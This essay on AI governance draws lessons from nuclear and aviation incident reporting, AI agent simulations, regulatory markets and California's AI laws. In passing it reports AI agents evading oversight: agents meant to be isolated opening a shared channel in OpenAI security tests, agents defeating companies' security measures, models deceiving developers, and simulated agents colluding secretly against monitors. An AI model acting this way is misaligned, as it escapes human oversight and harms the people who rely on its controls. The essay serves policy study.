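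On 28 March 1979, operators of another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, misread a stuck valve in the same way. The reactor had been running near full power, and about half of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

A presidential commission criticised the nuclear industry for failing to learn from earlier incidents and urged it to set and police its own standards. By December 1979, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

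The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Plants send INPO reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes. Its analysts pick out the few that could have become serious and send every plant a description with recommended changes. INPO's inspectors check on their next visit whether the plant has made those changes. Such a system would probably have carried the warning from Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island.

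The inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant. They watch control-room work and repairs, grade the plant, and report to the company's chief executive. According to Rees, chief executives also learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and none of them wanted to have the worst plant.

### Why rivals shared bad news

Rees took his title from the industry's belief that another serious accident anywhere could shut down every company's reactors. A plant with poor safety therefore threatened the other companies, which had good reason to help fix it. They also had little to lose by sharing information, because most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies and did not compete for customers. INPO kept its reports confidential, and the industry's mutual insurer took the institute's grades into account.

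Peer pressure still needed a regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not solved the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and senior executives left in 1988.

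Some of these conditions are missing in AI. A serious accident at one AI company could bring strict rules for all, so the companies share an interest in preventing one. But they compete for the same customers, and a frank report of what went wrong may reveal what an unreleased model can do. The industry also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant that ignored its peers.

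### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation adopted confidential reporting after a similar missed warning. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but word did not reach pilots at TWA.

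The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details, warn the authorities about urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The programme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

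Reports do not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years. The data was available before the collision, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

### How much safer did reporting make them?

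Both industries became much safer. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from less than 60 per cent of their maximum to more than 80 per cent. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that air passengers' risk of dying worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

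Other changes could explain much of this. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new requirements, operators gained experience, and companies closed some of their worst reactors. Since every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. Airlines got more reliable engines, better flight simulators, and devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or another aircraft. Regulators ordered the ground-warning devices after the TWA crash, so that accident led to more than one remedy. By Barnett's figures, the risk of flying has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s, with no obvious change in that trend when confidential reporting began.

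The better evidence comes from individual hazards. Investigators can show that a warning described an accident before it happened but did not reach the people who needed it. Such cases make it likely that reporting prevented some accidents, but they don't show how many.

INPO's inspections also missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid. Less than a centimetre of steel lining was holding back the cooling water. Inspectors from INPO and the government had visited the plant for years while the hole grew.

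Operators also learn less from near misses in other countries. In December 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety pumps. The French strengthened their flood defences, but the owner of Japan's Fukushima plant did not adequately protect the plant's emergency power supply from flooding, and a tsunami knocked out most of it in 2011. This happened even though the world's operators had by then belonged to a common association, modelled partly on INPO, for more than twenty years.

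### Reporting AI incidents

Researchers have proposed copying these systems for at least six years. Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that AI developers share information about incidents, and a public AI Incident Database opened the same year. The database relies mostly on news reports, so it contains little about failures that companies notice and fix internally. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, but the Forum does not inspect and grade its members as INPO does.

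California has gone further by making some reports compulsory. SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Legislature exempted them from the public records law.

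The exemption should encourage companies to be candid, but it also keeps the details from rival developers who could use them. The office must publish an anonymous summary once a year, starting in 2027. By contrast, an INPO report shows a plant manager which valve to check, and it arrives well before an annual report would.

SB 53 also covers near misses poorly. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer count without any injury. After the Hugging Face breach, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider adding such loss-of-control incidents to the definition, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The experts' recommendations of 18 November 2026 include wider incident reporting but do not change the law by themselves.

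Somebody also has to investigate incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA, has public funding, and can compel airlines and manufacturers to hand over evidence. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. METR's inquiry used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR analyzed the messages with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. Its findings may still be correct, and few outsiders could have read so many messages without AI. But an investigator that depends on the company for tools and access may struggle to continue if the company objects.

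Near-miss reporting works best when a small failure follows the same path as a large one. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse, for example, would have done much more damage at full power. But if an AI system behaves well only because it is too weak to take control, as Yudkowsky fears, its developers could be in danger despite years of clean reports. Reporting would still catch careless access controls, ignored alarms and clumsy attempts at deception.

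### Putting AI agents under different rules

Simulations let researchers watch a rule fail without harming anyone. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a well-known example. Five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses. The researchers ran the game for up to 12 simulated months and created versions with the same structure about grazing land and pollution.

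The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, forever. A small excess ruins them. If each takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but the lake holds only 40.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, and most fished the simulated lake until it was empty. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did worse when they could not talk to one another, and better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they planned to. Many runs failed because the agents did not work out how their catch would affect the group later.

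A 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave AI agents a choice of institutions, adapting the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which most human players eventually chose a group that could punish free-riders. Some models reached and sustained high levels of cooperation, while others cooperated on and off or gradually stopped contributing. Models designed to reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less than some older ones. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily easier to govern with the same rules.

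In January 2026, Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules for AI agents running competing companies in a simulated market. The agents could earn more by secretly colluding to limit competition. One version had no rule against collusion, and another prohibited it in the agents' instructions. In the third, software monitored the agents for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a public list. The researchers ran each version 90 times, with several combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without rules and about 6 per cent of those with automatic penalties. The written prohibition alone made no reliable difference.

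The result is clear because the agents and the market stayed the same while the rules changed. But the researchers designed the market and wrote the software to detect collusion in it. Real companies would look for forms of collusion the software could not detect, and would lobby against the penalties.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (November 2026), Törnberg proposed turning such comparisons into a research field. He would give matched groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, and repeat each trial many times. Researchers could also test rules in combination, since a rule that works alone may fail alongside another. For example, requiring agents to review others' papers before they can publish might increase checking but also lead them to trade favourable reviews.

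He would measure what a group achieves separately from whether it stays within the limits people set, because a rule could improve one and worsen the other. He has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, where every rule has a version number and a public log records decisions. He reports no results from it yet, and he has a stake in the idea because he designed and runs the journal.

### Would the results apply to governments?

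The findings apply most directly to AI agents. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the agents were supposed to be isolated, but they set up a shared message channel and divided the work among themselves. A company could test similar groups of agents under several sets of monitoring rules before giving any of them a real task. It would have to repeat the tests for each new model, because the models in the earlier studies behaved so differently.

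Governments and companies differ from these agents in important ways. An agent in GovSim has no voters, no rivals within its own cabinet and no memory of past wars, and the simulation's five players are often copies of one model. Törnberg warns that agents that look independent may share the same errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence. The models' training data may also include accounts of the original experiments, in which case the models may simply repeat what the human players did.

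Simulation can still reveal a bad rule. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a policy paper without experiments, Paz argues that simulations are more useful for finding side effects than for predicting outcomes. He expects companies to respond to risk categories by redesigning products to fall just outside them. If simulated companies quickly find a loophole in a draft treaty, real ones will probably find it too. But a treaty may have loopholes that simulated agents miss, because they may lack the motive or ingenuity of a government at risk of losing its position.

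### Exercises with human players

Exercises with people provide some of what AI agents lack. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and gave the same decisions to language models that simulated such teams. The choices were similar overall, but the models differed from the experts in particular actions and could be more aggressive. A government that relied only on simulated teams might misjudge how a crisis would escalate.

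In an exercise called Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years of progress. Its organisers reviewed 43 games played over four years and reported that races between the players were often destabilising, and that good outcomes usually required cooperation between countries. These are impressions from people who designed and ran the games, without a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how players reason than of how likely a race is.

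Officials can learn from an exercise who has the authority to make a decision or which telephone number is out of date. From January to August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed the response to a fictional flu pandemic that began in China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and states struggled to obtain protective equipment. Both problems recurred in the COVID-19 pandemic a few months later, because officials had too little time, money or urgency to fix them. Problems found in a rehearsal of an emergency AI shutdown could also go unfixed unless somebody had a duty to correct them.

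### Trying several rules at once

Suppose governments want to compare three rules, and each needs two years to show its effects. Trying them one after another takes six years, while trying them in three places at once takes two. But running the trials in parallel can't shorten the two years each rule needs, and no trial can build on the results of another.

In 1996 Florida became the first American state to phase in driving privileges for teenagers. Other states followed with different limits on driving at night or with passengers, which let researchers compare the results. In 2011 Scott Masten and colleagues reported that fatal crash rates among 16-year-olds were 26 per cent lower under the strongest rules than where neither limit applied. Among 18-year-olds the rates were 12 per cent higher, perhaps because some teenagers had postponed learning to drive. It took researchers 15 years to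 report this pattern, even with dozens of states to compare, frequent accidents and good records.

AI rules already differ between countries, though few governments have designed them to be compared. Under a Chinese standard, developers test their models on at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Hadfield and Clark, who describe the standard, say that nobody yet knows how it affects the quality or cost of the systems. Different rules in two countries provide a useful trial only once somebody measures the results in the same way.

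### Regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) want private organisations to try different ways of regulating AI, an idea they first circulated in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't write detailed technical rules fast enough, but that voters should not have to leave the goals of regulation to industry.

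Under their proposal, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods meet it. Each car company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators write requirements, inspect the companies and can impose fines. The government audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients cause too many accidents. Regulators compete on cost and convenience, but in principle cannot gain business by lowering safety, because they must all meet the same target.

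Hadfield and Clark's example for advanced AI models is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. A government would set a date after which every developer would need a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert panel would decide whether each testing company's methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. The panel would start with that general standard and make it more specific as it saw which methods worked.

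They also imagine a market across borders, with seven regulators checking whether facial recognition treats different groups fairly.

| Regulators | Method | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Check whether the training data represent every group | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on the system in use | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
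| 7 | Ask a panel of people, like a jury, to judge test cases | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, while one that hires regulator 1 needs a second regulator to enter country C. Governments don't have to agree on a single method. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with an attempt to harmonise medical device rules, which began in 1992 and failed after twenty years. If the countries also shared their results, they could learn which methods missed the largest number of unfair systems.

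### Could regulators compete by being lax?

A company that pays its own regulator has a reason to choose an undemanding one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and give two cautionary examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies that had no formal government oversight gave high ratings to bad investments. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the FAA had let Boeing do much of the certification work and had too little money to supervise it properly.

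They answer that governments must be able and willing to withdraw licences. A government might find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, and competitors would have a reason to report a regulator that cheated. But governments would still need money and technical staff, and the plan cannot make them act against an industry they want to protect. A crisis could instead lead legislators to take over the detailed rules themselves. If regulators and companies expected this, they might not invest in the system.

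The market for regulators might also be too small. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not support several competing regulators. If six companies build the most advanced models and a regulator needs three clients to stay in business, only two regulators can survive. Recruitment software has many more producers, so a market for regulating it would be easier to sustain, but we would learn less from it about catastrophic risks.

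Judging regulators by results is also difficult when the result is a rare disaster. Suppose ten regulators operate for five years. If each regulator's methods leave a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, the chance of seeing none is about 95 per cent. If the annual risk is ten times higher, the chance of seeing none is still about 60 per cent. A clean record would do little to distinguish a good regulator from a bad one. Governments would have to rely on indirect measures such as test results and near misses, and companies could learn to improve their results on these measures without becoming safer.

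### California's voluntary version

California adopted part of this approach in SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a register of AI auditors and bars them from checking their own earlier work or having financial interests likely to impair their judgement.

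SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, so it lacks the most important element of a regulatory market. It also gives developers less incentive to take part than its supporters first intended. The bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), this protection took the form of a legal presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The summary of the final law no longer includes this protection.

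Instead, in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give it. Dropping the stronger protection reduced companies' temptation to seek an easy certificate, but it also gave them less reason to seek one at all.

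The software industry group BSA opposed the bill as premature and said it did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent. The objection has some merit, because methods for testing advanced models are still immature. But waiting would also delay the experience that might improve them. Verifiers have to report their methods and relevant sources of funding every year, which would let the state compare approaches and spot conflicts of interest.

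The law gave the agency until January 2028, but on 18 September Newsom ordered it to publish the requirements for verifiers by 1 May 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists among its reasons that AI agents had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. Even on the faster schedule, verifiers' first annual reports are not due until at least 12 months after designation, which is May 2028 at the earliest. Those reports would be of little use to anyone who expects to have only two years to learn.

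The experts Newsom convened, including Hadfield, helped the agency prepare a stronger plan. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and release their models. It also recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI that designs its own successors. Compulsory testing would bring California much closer to a regulatory market, though the governor's summary does not specify whether verifiers would compete for clients.

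### Risks that cross borders

Parallel trials work well when a bad rule mainly harms the place that adopted it. If one state lets inexperienced teenagers drive at night, its neighbours can watch its accident rate without having more accidents themselves. But if a state lets a company build an AI system that escapes control, neighbours with stricter rules could suffer just as much, and comparing the states would then show no benefit from the stricter rules.

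More trials can also mean more chances of disaster. If ten countries try different rules, and each rule has an independent 2 per cent chance of allowing a catastrophe that spreads everywhere, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 per cent. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a common minimum for the most dangerous activities and experimenting only above it. They could safely try different reporting forms, audit methods and whistleblower protections in different countries, but not different amounts of freedom for a self-improving AI system.

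California's proposed limit on AI self-improvement shows how hard it can be to tell whether a precaution worked. The state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, by the state government's count, so its rules could reach much of the industry. But companies might move the work elsewhere, and foreign developers could continue. If no catastrophe followed, Californians would not know whether the limit had prevented one.
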